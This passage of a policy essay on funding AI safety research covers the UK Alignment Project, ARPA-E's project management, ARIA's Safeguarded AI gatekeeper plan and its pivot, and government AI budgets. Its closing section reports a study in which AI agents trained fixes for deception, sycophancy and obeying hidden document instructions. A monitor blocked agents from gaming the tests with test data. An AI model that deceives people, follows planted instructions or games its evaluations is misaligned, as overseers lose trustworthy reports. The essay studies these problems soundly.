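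Proposals also had to pass all five of AISI's criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and a team and budget likely to deliver. This could count against a very innovative idea that scores poorly on practical use. None of the criteria covers whether the research would happen anyway, although applicants did have to explain in their budget why they needed the money. For its smaller Challenge Fund, AISI explicitly asks for research that would not otherwise take place.

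Applicants could ask for between £50,000 and £1 million, or occasionally more. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute joined at the same time. Earlier backers included Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The mean grant is about £450,000 if the whole £27 million goes to the 60 projects, though AISI did not say how much was cash and how much was computing credits. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects.

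Only 7.5 per cent of applications succeeded. If each unsuccessful short proposal took three working days to write, the applicants together lost about ten years of one person's work. Rejected applicants received no individual feedback, so most learned little from the effort. Without the short first stage, applicants would have lost much more time, because 800 teams would have written full proposals.

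The funded projects come from mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, and AISI picked out three to show the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read.
- Economists including Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying how rules and incentives affect an AI system, and what it should remember or forget.
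- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

No common score could rank these three, so the panel had to rely on judgement, whatever procedure AISI wrote down. The broad call brought in people from outside the usual AI safety groups, which a narrow one probably would not have done. Selection then narrowed the geographical range. Applications had come from 42 countries, while the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the 60 projects are in eight.

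The same announcement promised a second round in the summer of 2026. AISI later changed the project's website, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", without giving a reason, but promises other academic grants. There is no clear replacement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists the Challenge Fund, which pays up to £200,000 per project, and a scheme for making society more resilient to AI risks, but both are older than the Alignment Project, and the second has closed to applicants.

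AISI told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and reapply in a later round, which would have been the obvious next step for the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out. Without a second round, an economist who spent a month learning about alignment in order to apply may well go back to economics. Money may not be the obstacle for long, since the £120 million that the government promised AISI in October 2026 is more than four times the size of the whole fund.

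### Conflicts of interest in a small field

Few people understand alignment well enough to judge a difficult proposal, and many of them know one another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) names seven expert advisers as guiding the Alignment Project's research focus. One is Bengio, and LawZero received one of the project's grants. Another, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, a non-profit whose list of research problems AISI recommends to applicants looking for ideas. A third works at Google DeepMind. Open Philanthropy is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication that disclosed this when it reported the launch.

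None of this shows that anyone behaved badly. Bengio advised on the fund's direction, and nothing suggests that he took part in the decision on LawZero. It would be odd for an alignment fund to reject one of the world's best-known AI researchers because it had asked for his advice. But an unsuccessful applicant who gets no feedback and sees that an adviser's organisation was funded may reasonably wonder whether the connection helped. In its guidance to applicants, AISI said that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but it did not explain what a reviewer with a conflict would have to do.

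Company funders also bring a conflict of interest. Each funder in the coalition may score proposals by its own criteria, so if a team wants to show that a developer's safety training doesn't work, that developer could help decide whether to fund the research. The developer may be willing to fund it, but the team would be wise to assume otherwise and propose less critical research. Public money should pay for such research, and the company should have no vote on it.

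When an ARPA-E director has a conflict of interest over a proposal, another director runs the review and manages the project if it is selected. The Air Force gave each proposal to independent evaluators so that no single person could easily get a company selected. Independent scores are less useful when all the evaluators belong to the same circle and share its opinions about which ideas deserve serious attention.

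The ARPA model is more exposed to conflicts of interest than peer review because one person has so much say. A programme director arrives from the field, spends a few years funding people she knows, and then returns to work among them. A programme can manage these conflicts by publishing the advisers' and reviewers' interests, recusing people from decisions on their colleagues and close competitors, and having the director write down her reasons whenever she overrules the scores. This is more practical than banning everyone with a connection, which would leave her with reviewers who don't understand the proposals. A fund as broad as the Alignment Project can also send a proof to a mathematician with no ties to AI safety, who may miss why the proof matters but can say whether it is correct without worrying about offending people in the field.

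## Running the programme while AI changes

Active management, as in the ARPA model, lets the office-agent director change or stop a project after she has chosen her teams. She may need to do this if a team gets stuck in the first year, or if a company releases an agent that already resists hidden instructions. Many grant-makers instead leave teams alone until their final reports.

### What a director does after the award

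Before work starts, the director and the team agree on milestones, which are results due by a certain date. In the office-agent programme, one might be to halve the success rate of the attackers' best method within six months. According to *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of the National Academies' official review of the agency, the team then sends in a report every quarter and meets the director, who rates the project green, yellow or red. Green means that the project is meeting its milestones, and yellow that it has missed some but can recover. Red means that it has missed a major "go/no-go" milestone and may not recover.

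A missed milestone starts a discussion and does not automatically end the project. If the target was too ambitious, the director may lower it, postpone it or drop it. If the team met every target easily, she may make the later ones harder. A struggling project can appear to be on track because someone lowered its target, so the director should keep the original target on file next to the new one. ARPA-E's database recorded when staff added or deleted a milestone, but did not separately record changes to existing ones.

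Stopping a project helps the others only if the director can spend the money elsewhere. A director who has to return unspent money at the end of each financial year has a reason to keep a weak project going. Azoulay and colleagues mention that DARPA's managers in the 1960s had "no-year money", which the agency could carry over from year to year. ARPA-E sets aside the full cost of each project at the start, because Congress could cut its budget to zero the following year. This protects researchers from later budget cuts but leaves less money for new ideas.

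### How often ARPA-E changed its projects

The average ARPA-E award was $2.3 million. According to the National Academies, budgets grew by an average of $0.2 million after the start, and projects ran half a year longer than planned. Milestones were added or deleted in at least 45 per cent of projects, and about once a year or more in 17 per cent. Azoulay and colleagues also found that ARPA-E was more likely to expand a project's budget or timetable than to cut it.

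ARPA-E stopped few projects early. The National Academies count 25 out of 440 completed projects, or about 6 per cent, but in the same chapter they say that only 234 projects had finished by the end of 2015, which would make the share about 11 per cent. Missing milestones was the most common reason for cancellation, and all but three of the cancelled projects had a red rating at the end.

Only 7 per cent of all quarterly ratings were red, while 38 per cent were yellow and 55 per cent were green. The table shows how a project's rating in one quarter related to its rating in the next.

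| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of ARPA-E projects rated red had a better rating three months later. If that rate held every quarter, more than half would improve within six months. The true odds were probably somewhat worse, because the figure leaves out projects that ARPA-E cancelled before their next rating. Even so, a rule that ended every project after two red quarters would have stopped some that could recover, such as one rated red because its lead researcher had been ill. ARPA-E left the decision to its directors, and some projects with several red quarters in a row later improved and ran to the end.

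Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, report that directors changed timetables especially often and responded more to poor performance than to good. Projects that had their time or money cut produced fewer early results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This comparison cannot show whether directors correctly picked out weak projects or the cuts disrupted work that was going well. Goldstein and Kearney also did the analysis for the National Academies, so the two accounts are not independent.

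One might expect an agency that looks for risky ideas to stop more than one project in ten. But when projects last only two or three years, a director may not be sure an idea has failed until most of the money is spent. She may also find it hard to give up on people she chose herself.

### What it is worth to be able to stop

Economists call the freedom to stop, expand or delay a project a "real option". The option is worth more when the project's outcome is more uncertain.

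Suppose a project has two stages. The first costs £2 million and the second £8 million, and success would be worth £40 million to the public. The method has a 30 per cent chance of looking promising after the first stage. If it does, the second stage has a 60 per cent chance of success. If it doesn't, the chance is 5 per cent.

Without a review, the government pays for both stages regardless of how the first one goes. A review lets it pay for the second stage only if the method looks promising. The last column is for a less reliable review, which wrongly stops a fifth of the promising projects and lets through a fifth of the others. All amounts are averages over many such projects.

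| | No review | Accurate review | Less reliable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £10.0m | £4.4m | £5.0m |
| Chance of success | 21.5% | 18% | 15.1% |
| Benefit | £8.6m | £7.2m | £6.0m |
| Benefit minus cost | −£1.4m | +£2.8m | +£1.0m |

The accurate review saves £5.6 million on second stages and gives up £1.4 million in unlikely successes, a net gain of £4.2 million per project. That is enough to make a project worth funding when it otherwise wouldn't be. With £44 million, the government could start ten projects with a review and expect nearly two successes, compared with slightly less than one without a review. The less reliable review loses much of this advantage, so the director should spend some money on good tests at the end of the first stage.

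The calculation leaves out the effect on researchers. A doctoral student needs funding for several years, and a good engineer may turn down a job that could end at the next review. If this effect lowered the chance of a promising first stage from 30 to 20 per cent, the gain with an accurate review would fall from £2.8 million to £1.2 million. One review between the stages would still be worthwhile, but monthly reviews would worry researchers more and reveal little new.

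Reviews can also change what researchers attempt, because a team that fears the next review will propose milestones it is sure to meet. The National Academies cite the economist Gustavo Manso, whose work suggests that strict rules for stopping projects suit people improving a known technology, while people exploring a new one need time and some tolerance of failure. DARPA may have run into this conflict under Tony Tether, its director from 2001. He made more use of milestones that could end a project, and the share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers fell by half. He was also moving the agency towards applied work, so milestones were probably not the only reason.

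A director can reduce the harm cheaply by announcing review dates in advance and paying a few months' salaries when she stops a project. In the example, a £300,000 payment to each stopped team would cost an average of £210,000 per project, a small part of the £4.2 million that the review is worth.

### Safeguarded AI and the gatekeeper

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme had to change much more than a few milestones. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, with £59 million from ARIA. Dalrymple, a software engineer, had spent years on the idea that mathematics could make AI trustworthy. According to Ammann, his successor, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in places such as power grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade people that powerful AI should reach users only through a "gatekeeper".

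People usually use an AI model by typing a request, and the model's answer comes with no guarantee. With a gatekeeper, the model would have to prove that its answer met a safety rule before anyone could use it. Consider an AI system that designs the controls for a pump filling a water tank:

1. Engineers, with the AI's help, write a "world model", a description of how the tank behaves. The pump adds at most 10 litres a minute, nothing else adds water, and a sensor reads the level every five minutes.
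2. They write a "specification", the rule that the system must obey. Here, the tank must never hold more than 1,000 litres.
3. The AI proposes a controller. At each reading, it runs the pump if the tank holds less than 900 litres and otherwise switches it off.
4. The AI supplies a proof. The pump can add at most 50 litres between readings, so a tank with less than 900 litres will have less than 950 at the next one. From 900 litres upwards the pump is off and the level cannot rise. A tank that starts below 950 litres will therefore stay below 950.
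5. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof. If every step is correct, the gatekeeper lets people use the controller.
6. Once the controller is running, a monitor compares the tank with the world model. If the level rises by 80 litres in five minutes, the world model is wrong and a simple backup takes over.

A bad proof will fail the check, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it. As with the CompCert compiler, though, the proof applies to the real system only if its assumptions hold there. If it assumes that no rain gets into the tank and some does, the tank may overflow even though the proof is correct.

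A power grid is far harder to describe because demand and weather are uncertain. For such systems, the proof would usually put an upper limit on the probability of harm, for example relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing.

The first of ARIA's three technical areas was to build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Ammann's programme lists 22 theory projects in this area, which together should produce a single dissertation-length definition of the necessary languages. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice from early 2025, offered a further £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the software.

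The second area was machine learning. An archived call from Ammann's programme offered £18 million to one non-profit to develop AI that could use the tools. ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

The third area was applying the results. Nine teams had funding for this by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). A team led by the start-up HASH, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply and built mathematical models of how the drugs move.

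### Cancelling the machine-learning phase

The £18 million call was open by 27 June 2025, according to DevelopmentAid's grants listing *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed and explained why on 28 November.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, as had measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the skills the new organisation was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant.

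It had not occurred to Dalrymple that he could stop so late. When he mentioned his doubts to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

Later evidence supports this forecast. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter published in SoTA Letters, Ammann cites a 2025 test with more than 12,000 specifications. Off-the-shelf models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. She also reports that a team used a general-purpose model, with no special training in proofs, to rewrite a widely used compression program, and proved that decompressing a file always returns the original data.

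These results suggest that a specialised model was no longer essential, though Ammann chose the examples while encouraging people to apply to her programme. The 12,000 tasks also came with specifications already written, and she admits that getting the specification right for a real system is still hard. The £18 million would probably have bought little that companies weren't about to provide, but better models won't automatically remove all of the remaining difficulty.

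### A new director and a new plan

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of applications in areas such as energy and clinical trials, and moved the focus to cyber-security. Teams already at work could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well.

Dalrymple handed over to Ammann by the end of April and stayed on as technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as a benefit of fixed terms, which it says push directors to cut projects that aren't working. It also argues that programmes should continue after the people who started them leave.

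The ARPA-E data gives some support to this. About 70 per cent of the agency's projects changed director at least once, and the National Academies found no sign that these projects were more likely to end early or badly. They were more likely to lead to a patent application, but this may be because projects that overran had more time both to lose a director and to apply for a patent.

ARIA's own handover was a mild test of the theory. The transition was easier because Ammann had helped run the programme since before it began and the contracts of the teams building the tools did not change, but an outsider might have questioned the plan more. ARIA also changed chief executive in February, when Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS at DARPA, took over. ARIA's latest list of the programme's team does not include Ammann or name another director, although the announcement of her appointment is still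 online.

The plan that Ammann published in May 2026 has two technical areas where the original had three.

| Part of the programme | Original plan, 2024 | Revised plan, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Mainly for AI that controls physical systems | Also for software, computer hardware and scientific models |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a specialised non-profit | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
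| Applications | Energy, clinical trials, telecommunications and others | Cyber-security first, other fields later |
| Wider aim | Agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a gatekeeper | A society better able to withstand harm, including AI-enabled attacks |

ARIA argues for starting with cyber-security because defenders have to protect every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one that works. It argues that AI makes this worse by helping more people find weaknesses. Proofs could rule out whole classes of error at once, whereas repairs fix one error at a time.

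Ammann's programme offered £20 million for cyber-security projects and accepted applications until 1 July 2026. By October it had eight projects, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA puts their total at £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team attacks what they build. This schedule gives them six or seven rounds of feedback a year, compared with four at ARPA-E, and suits a field where the best available model may change between sprints.

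The announced sums are hard to fit into the budget. If ARIA spent £14.2 million on the first round of software, £18 million more on tools and £22 million on the eight projects, it would have less than £5 million left for the theory teams, the earlier applications and everything else. At least one of these amounts has probably changed. Innovate UK Business Connect reports that ARIA has also invited more teams to apply by 31 October 2026 for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, so a team that started in January 2027 would have time for about six sprints.

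### How the toolkit is supposed to work

In November 2025 Dalrymple's favourite idea for a demonstration was a firewall, a program that decides which messages may enter a network. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send some messages over the internet that once had their own wires. With the finished toolkit, people could build a verified firewall roughly as follows:

1. An engineer states the rule in ordinary language, such as "let in messages only from approved machines".
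2. An AI model turns this into an exact specification. The software then shows the engineer cases she may have missed, such as a message from a machine whose approval ran out while the message was on its way. She decides what should happen.
3. Many AI agents write parts of the program and look for proofs at the same time. Each works on its own copy of a shared database, so that none has to wait for the others.
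4. The database accepts a claim that a part is correct only if the proof passes the check. Other agents can then build on that part.
5. If the engineer changes the rule, the toolkit points to the parts that no longer obey it, and the agents repair them without starting again.

The programme includes theory projects because engineers describe different parts of real systems with different kinds of mathematics. A grid controller, for example, may combine ordinary software with a neural network and has to cope with uncertain weather. Ammann wants one language in which all these descriptions fit together. She compares this ambition to the relational model of 1970, which underlies most business databases today.

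Some of the remaining problems are social. Someone has to choose how much risk is acceptable, and the people who would suffer from a failure should have a say. A regulator also needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system a company has actually installed.

### Was ARIA right to stop?

The decision was almost certainly right financially. ARIA had not yet signed the £18 million contract, so it could use nearly a third of the programme's budget for something else without dismissing any researchers. The Treasury saved nothing, because the money stayed in the programme. The decision resembles the review in the worked example, except that the new information came from companies outside the programme rather than from a first stage.

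The decision also hurt the applicants. ARIA had funded up to five teams to prepare proposals, but the winner would have had to build or lead a new organisation, and some applicants may have been planning to leave their jobs. ARIA's published account is an interview with Dalrymple and doesn't include their side. They might reasonably have preferred to hear about his doubts in September, or have argued that a non-profit with strong governance was worth having even if its models were no better than a company's. The programme now depends on general-purpose models from companies, and Ammann's list of open questions includes whether such models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

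Independent critics have also questioned how freely ARIA can spend. Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, report that the agency gave large awards to American companies and investors, including one whose British subsidiary was a day old. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, said it was unclear how this helped Britain. ARIA replied that more than 80 per cent of its funding goes to teams based in the UK and that its contracts protect the country's interests. The article concerns the same freedom from ordinary controls that let three or four people cancel an £18 million competition in a few conversations, though it isn't about Safeguarded AI.

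The programme's bigger loss was its original purpose. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme no longer relies on it. Dalrymple had assumed that companies might not make dangerous, dual-use AI openly available, which would have left room for a safer way to use it. ARIA now says that events have disproved that assumption. Rapid progress gave the programme better tools but hurt it by putting powerful models into general use before a gatekeeper was available.

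The new plan may well do more good than the old one, since secure software is useful whatever happens to AI. But the original aim was to control what powerful AI systems could do, whereas a verified firewall protects a water company from attackers. Counting the whole £59 million as spending on controlling AI therefore now overstates that spending. ARIA also expects AI companies to use its tools to train stronger models, which makes the programme even harder to classify.

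ARIA deserves credit for publishing both plans and giving its reasons, because many agencies would have quietly renamed the work. But when a programme can replace its goal halfway through, it is hard to show that it has failed, whatever it produces. A director who changes the goal should say what result would show that the new goal was a mistake. Ammann defines success in the narrow sense as "credible proof points", which leaves a lot of room for argument in 2027 about whether the programme succeeded.

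Dalrymple's decision also depended too much on a lucky conversation. A director in a fast-moving field could plan to ask the same question before each call for proposals, by testing the best available models on a sample of the work she is about to fund. The office-agent director already plans to test the best agent on the market at 18 and 36 months, and she could also do so before offering a prize, at little extra cost. A test like this in June 2025 might have saved ARIA's applicants months of work, although models were weaker then than in November, and the results might not have changed Dalrymple's mind.

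## Moving money and researchers towards safety

ARIA moved £18 million from one kind of AI research to another after a few conversations. A government that wants to shift its whole AI budget towards safety first has to know what it spends on safety now, and then find researchers willing and able to do more safety research.

### How governments divide their AI money

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) requested $655 million for AI in its 2026 budget, up from $636 million in 2024. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the chapter that explains the request, gives no separate figure for safety. It lists robust and explainable AI alongside robotics and faster chips, and the total also covers education and computers. NSF adds that the money may overlap with its other programmes.

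NSF wanted to cut AI funding in its computer-science directorate by 17 per cent, from $342 million to $285 million, but raise it from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from $2 million to $24 million in the earth sciences. Most of that increase would probably have gone to scientists who use AI, leaving less for the directorate where an alignment researcher would normally apply. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that NSF as a whole was due to lose more than half its budget. AI's share of the agency's spending would therefore have risen from about 7 per cent to about 17 per cent, with hardly any new money for AI.

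Totals for the whole US government have other problems. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported an earlier request for $3.1 billion for AI research, of which $1.2 billion was for projects mainly about something else. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, counts only non-defence spending in these totals. The total would therefore leave out a safety project at DARPA but might include a study of crop disease that used AI.

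The table sets the NSF figure beside public AI money in the UK, the EU and China.

| Place | Public AI money | Part labelled safety | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $655 million requested by NSF for 2026 | No separate figure | Research, education and computing at one agency |
| United Kingdom | More than £700 million in the October 2026 package | £120 million for AISI | New announcements, many of them for cyber-security, biosecurity or British companies |
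| European Union | Up to €10 billion for gigafactories | No separate figure | EU and national money for computing centres with no research mission |
| China | $138 billion for a state-backed venture fund | No separate figure | Investment in strategic technologies |

The table does not show what share of its AI money each government spends on safety, although dividing the third column by the second would suggest 17 per cent for the UK and nothing for the others. The British package leaves out existing university grants and Safeguarded AI, and AISI tests models as well as funding research. NSF pays for some safety research without counting it separately. The Chinese figure, from Eesley, covers investment in companies and is almost no guide to research.

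A funder could cheaply estimate the share of AI grants that go to safety by having two people sort a random sample of 200 by their main effect. If the true share were about 5 per cent, the estimate would usually be within 3 percentage points of it. The two people would sometimes disagree, but a published list of the disputed grants would be more useful than a label that each agency defines for itself.

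### Whether researchers follow the money

A larger safety budget achieves little if the researchers it funds keep working on the same topics as before. The economist Kyle Myers studied how far money changes what scientists work on, using medical research funded by the NIH. Most NIH grants go to scientists who propose their own topics, but the agency also issues targeted calls, which each set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as childhood brain tumours (Myers 2019, *Scientist led or mission oriented*). NIH staff told Myers that they used the calls to fill gaps in the agency's research, and sometimes because Congress had asked for work on a disease.

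Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, needed a way to measure a change of direction. He compared the text of each call with what each scientist had already published, using an algorithm that scores the similarity of two documents, a and b:

Similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b)

The sum runs over every topic j, and w(j, a) is the weight of that topic in document a. The weight rises with the number of times the topic appears in the document and is proportional to 1/√f, where f is how common the topic is across all documents, so rare topics count for more. Two papers that both discuss "patients" gain little in their score from that topic, while a shared virus that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much, other things being equal.

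Myers then examined about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, to see what made scientists apply. The average chance of a scientist applying to a given call was about one in 1,800. His model also allowed for competition, because a richer call attracts more rivals, who deter other applicants and so make the effect of money look smaller. In one version, this adjustment raised the estimated effect of money by about 70 per cent. Similarity still mattered about four times as much as money, with both measured in standard deviations (typical distances from the average).

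Myers estimated that a scientist would need four times as much funding, in expectation, to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to her previous work. In a 2018 draft, he put the extra funding at $1 million a year (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). This is a small change in topic. On his scale, a scientist who had tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys would make it by moving to a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV instead of one against dengue.

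Scientists who won targeted grants changed their work. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. Myers also found that targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the calls' extra cost.

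The estimate has two weaknesses. The NIH used its calls for neglected subjects, so some of the apparent cost of changing direction may have been the cost of persuading people to work on something unpopular. Myers also estimates that a 30 per cent change costs about $4 million, more than any common type of NIH grant pays, yet he often saw changes that large. Scientists must therefore often change direction for other reasons, such as a surprising result. The exact price is less certain than the finding that similarity matters more than money, which is supported by a plain chart of the raw data in the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

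### What it might cost to move 100 researchers

Suppose a government wants 100 established researchers to move into AI safety, and each needs the extra $1 million a year that Myers estimated for a small change. That would cost $100 million a year, about 15 per cent of NSF's request for AI, or $400 million over four years. Myers's figure for a 30 per cent change gives the same total. If the effect faded as quickly as it did at the NIH, the government would get 400 to 500 researcher-years of work, and many of the researchers might then return to their old subjects.

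The first 100 researchers would probably cost much less to move. Myers's estimate is for a typical scientist, whereas a programme needs only the people closest to its subject. In a country with 10,000 AI researchers, it could recruit just 1 per cent of them. The Alignment Project's average grant was about £450,000, or $600,000, and it turned most applicants away. At that price, 100 projects would cost about $60 million. But some of the grants went to people already working on safety, such as the team at LawZero, and the researchers who cost least to recruit are often already in the field.

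AI researchers may also find it easier to change subject than biologists. Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, while someone who studies AI models can use the same chips for a new question. Retraining can be quick too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) recruited 28 people as experienced human researchers for *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study of AI agents that do safety research. The recruits had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, less time than most doctorates take, and all had written a paper on at least one of the problems in the study.

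High pay in industry raises the cost of moving researchers towards safety. A biologist who ignores an NIH call can usually carry on with another grant, but an AI researcher may have an offer from a company. Suppose a university pays her $150,000 and a company would pay $600,000. A bigger grant would pay for more students and computing, but it wouldn't close the gap unless the funder let the university raise her salary. Grants are therefore better at changing what university researchers study than at bringing people back from companies.

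Researchers who move also risk their reputations. Undark (2025) describes a study of about 30 million papers and patents, which found that scientists faced a penalty when they moved outside their own expertise. Myers said in 2019 that he knew of no grant whose sole purpose was to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. AI would be a good field to try one in. A government could give 100 researchers $100,000 each to spend six months learning about safety, without expecting a paper at the end. This would cost $10 million, and the government could check three years later how many were still working on safety.

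### Supervisors, computing power and access

Even with more money, a government cannot quickly increase the number of people who know which safety questions are worth asking. Suppose a country has 50 people able to supervise safety research, each of whom takes one new doctoral student a year, and a doctorate takes four years. If one graduate in five becomes a supervisor and the rest join companies, the country will need about eight years to double its number of supervisors. Doubling the grants immediately would mostly add to the workload of the first 50. A funder can ease the shortage by pairing an alignment researcher with a supervisor from a neighbouring field, such as cryptography, but someone still has to judge whether the work is relevant to AI safety.

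Computing power is a fairly small obstacle to safety research on small models. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, each attempt to fix a model took about half an hour of training on one Nvidia chip. 1,600 attempts would therefore take about 800 chip-hours, or $3,200 at $4 an hour, plus the cost of testing the results. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and studying those takes far more computing power.

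Access to frontier models is harder to get. Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which they could do because its developer, Anthropic, gave them access. A university team limited to published models could not have repeated the experiment, and would not know whether its own results held for the companies' best models or for a model halfway through training.

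### American plans and what they have paid for

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended a programme of safety research on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. DARPA would lead it, working with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI.

A month earlier, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, had published a similar proposal, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025). Under it, DARPA and NSF would lead a consortium of universities, government and AI companies. The companies would supply computing credits and access to their models, and in return would see the results early and could use them commercially.

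Kraprayoon also proposed a fellowship for early-career researchers, at about $40 million a year including the grants it would award. Some fellows would do research, and others would spend a fixed term awarding small, fast grants. The second group would give the government technically skilled grant managers, but it would take people out of research in a field that is short of researchers. Kraprayoon suggested agencies could begin without new money by moving 5 to 10 per cent of their existing AI research funds. For NSF that would be about $33–66 million a year, less than AISI's annual budget.

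DARPA and NSF launched their AI Forge programme in June 2026. DARPA's guide for university teams, *AI Forge* (2026), sets out 15 research challenges. These include working out why an AI agent took a particular series of actions, containing an agent that its operators cannot trust, and designing tests that predict how an agent will behave in use. DARPA drew up the list after a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and plans to update it every six months.

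Much of this is safety research under another name. DARPA writes about reliability and "mission assurance", and Kraprayoon about assurance and security, so someone who searched budgets for the word "safety" could miss both. The military purpose affects the research, because DARPA wants controls that don't make a system worse at its mission. A team that found the safest agent was much slower might struggle to interest DARPA. Work on one of the challenges, how to evaluate AI systems that make scientific discoveries, could also help developers make those systems more capable.

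AI Forge is meant to give university researchers the two things they most lack, computing power and access to frontier models. But as of 24 October 2026, 15 months after the Action Plan, DARPA's *AI Forge* page listed no budget and no awards. DARPA still had to set up the forum of companies, universities and officials that will choose and manage the projects. The Genesis Mission, by contrast, had chosen its teams within eight months. DARPA describes the nearly 130 responses to its request for information as proof of urgent demand, but responding to such a request involves no commitment.

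NSF pays to train people who might later work on safety. Its scholarship programme for AI and cyber-security will support up to 25 projects a year, each with at most $2.5 million. The students may become good security engineers, but the programme isn't designed to produce alignment researchers.

### When AI agents do the research

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do some safety research themselves. They chose ten well-known failures, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and following instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, they picked a small published model that showed it and had five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on a fix.

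1. Other agents surveyed earlier research and wrote a shared summary.
2. Each of the five agents proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes.
5. Separate software scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it. They then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

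The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

Share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 60 to 80 per cent would close half the gap to 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gap closed on three to five tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. If a method closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, its overall score was zero, so an agent could not win by fixing only the easiest test. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

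The agents improved their scores on all ten failures. For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. These are good signs that the agents had changed how the models behaved and had not just learned the tests. But some gains were modest. In experiments on flattery, the agents closed less than 30 per cent of the gap.

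Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with the 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to write down an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead was probably luck. More surprisingly, agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own.

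An agent still cost only about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 before the cost of chips, while one person's eight-hour day would cost $1,200. Myers's problem also largely disappears for this kind of work, because researchers can redirect an agent to a new subject at almost no cost by changing its instructions.

The experiment on the unfinished Claude Opus 4.8 came closer to what a company would want to do. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours looking for training data that would correct all ten failures at once. Its best solution, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its solution, so the comparison favours that solution.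 Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

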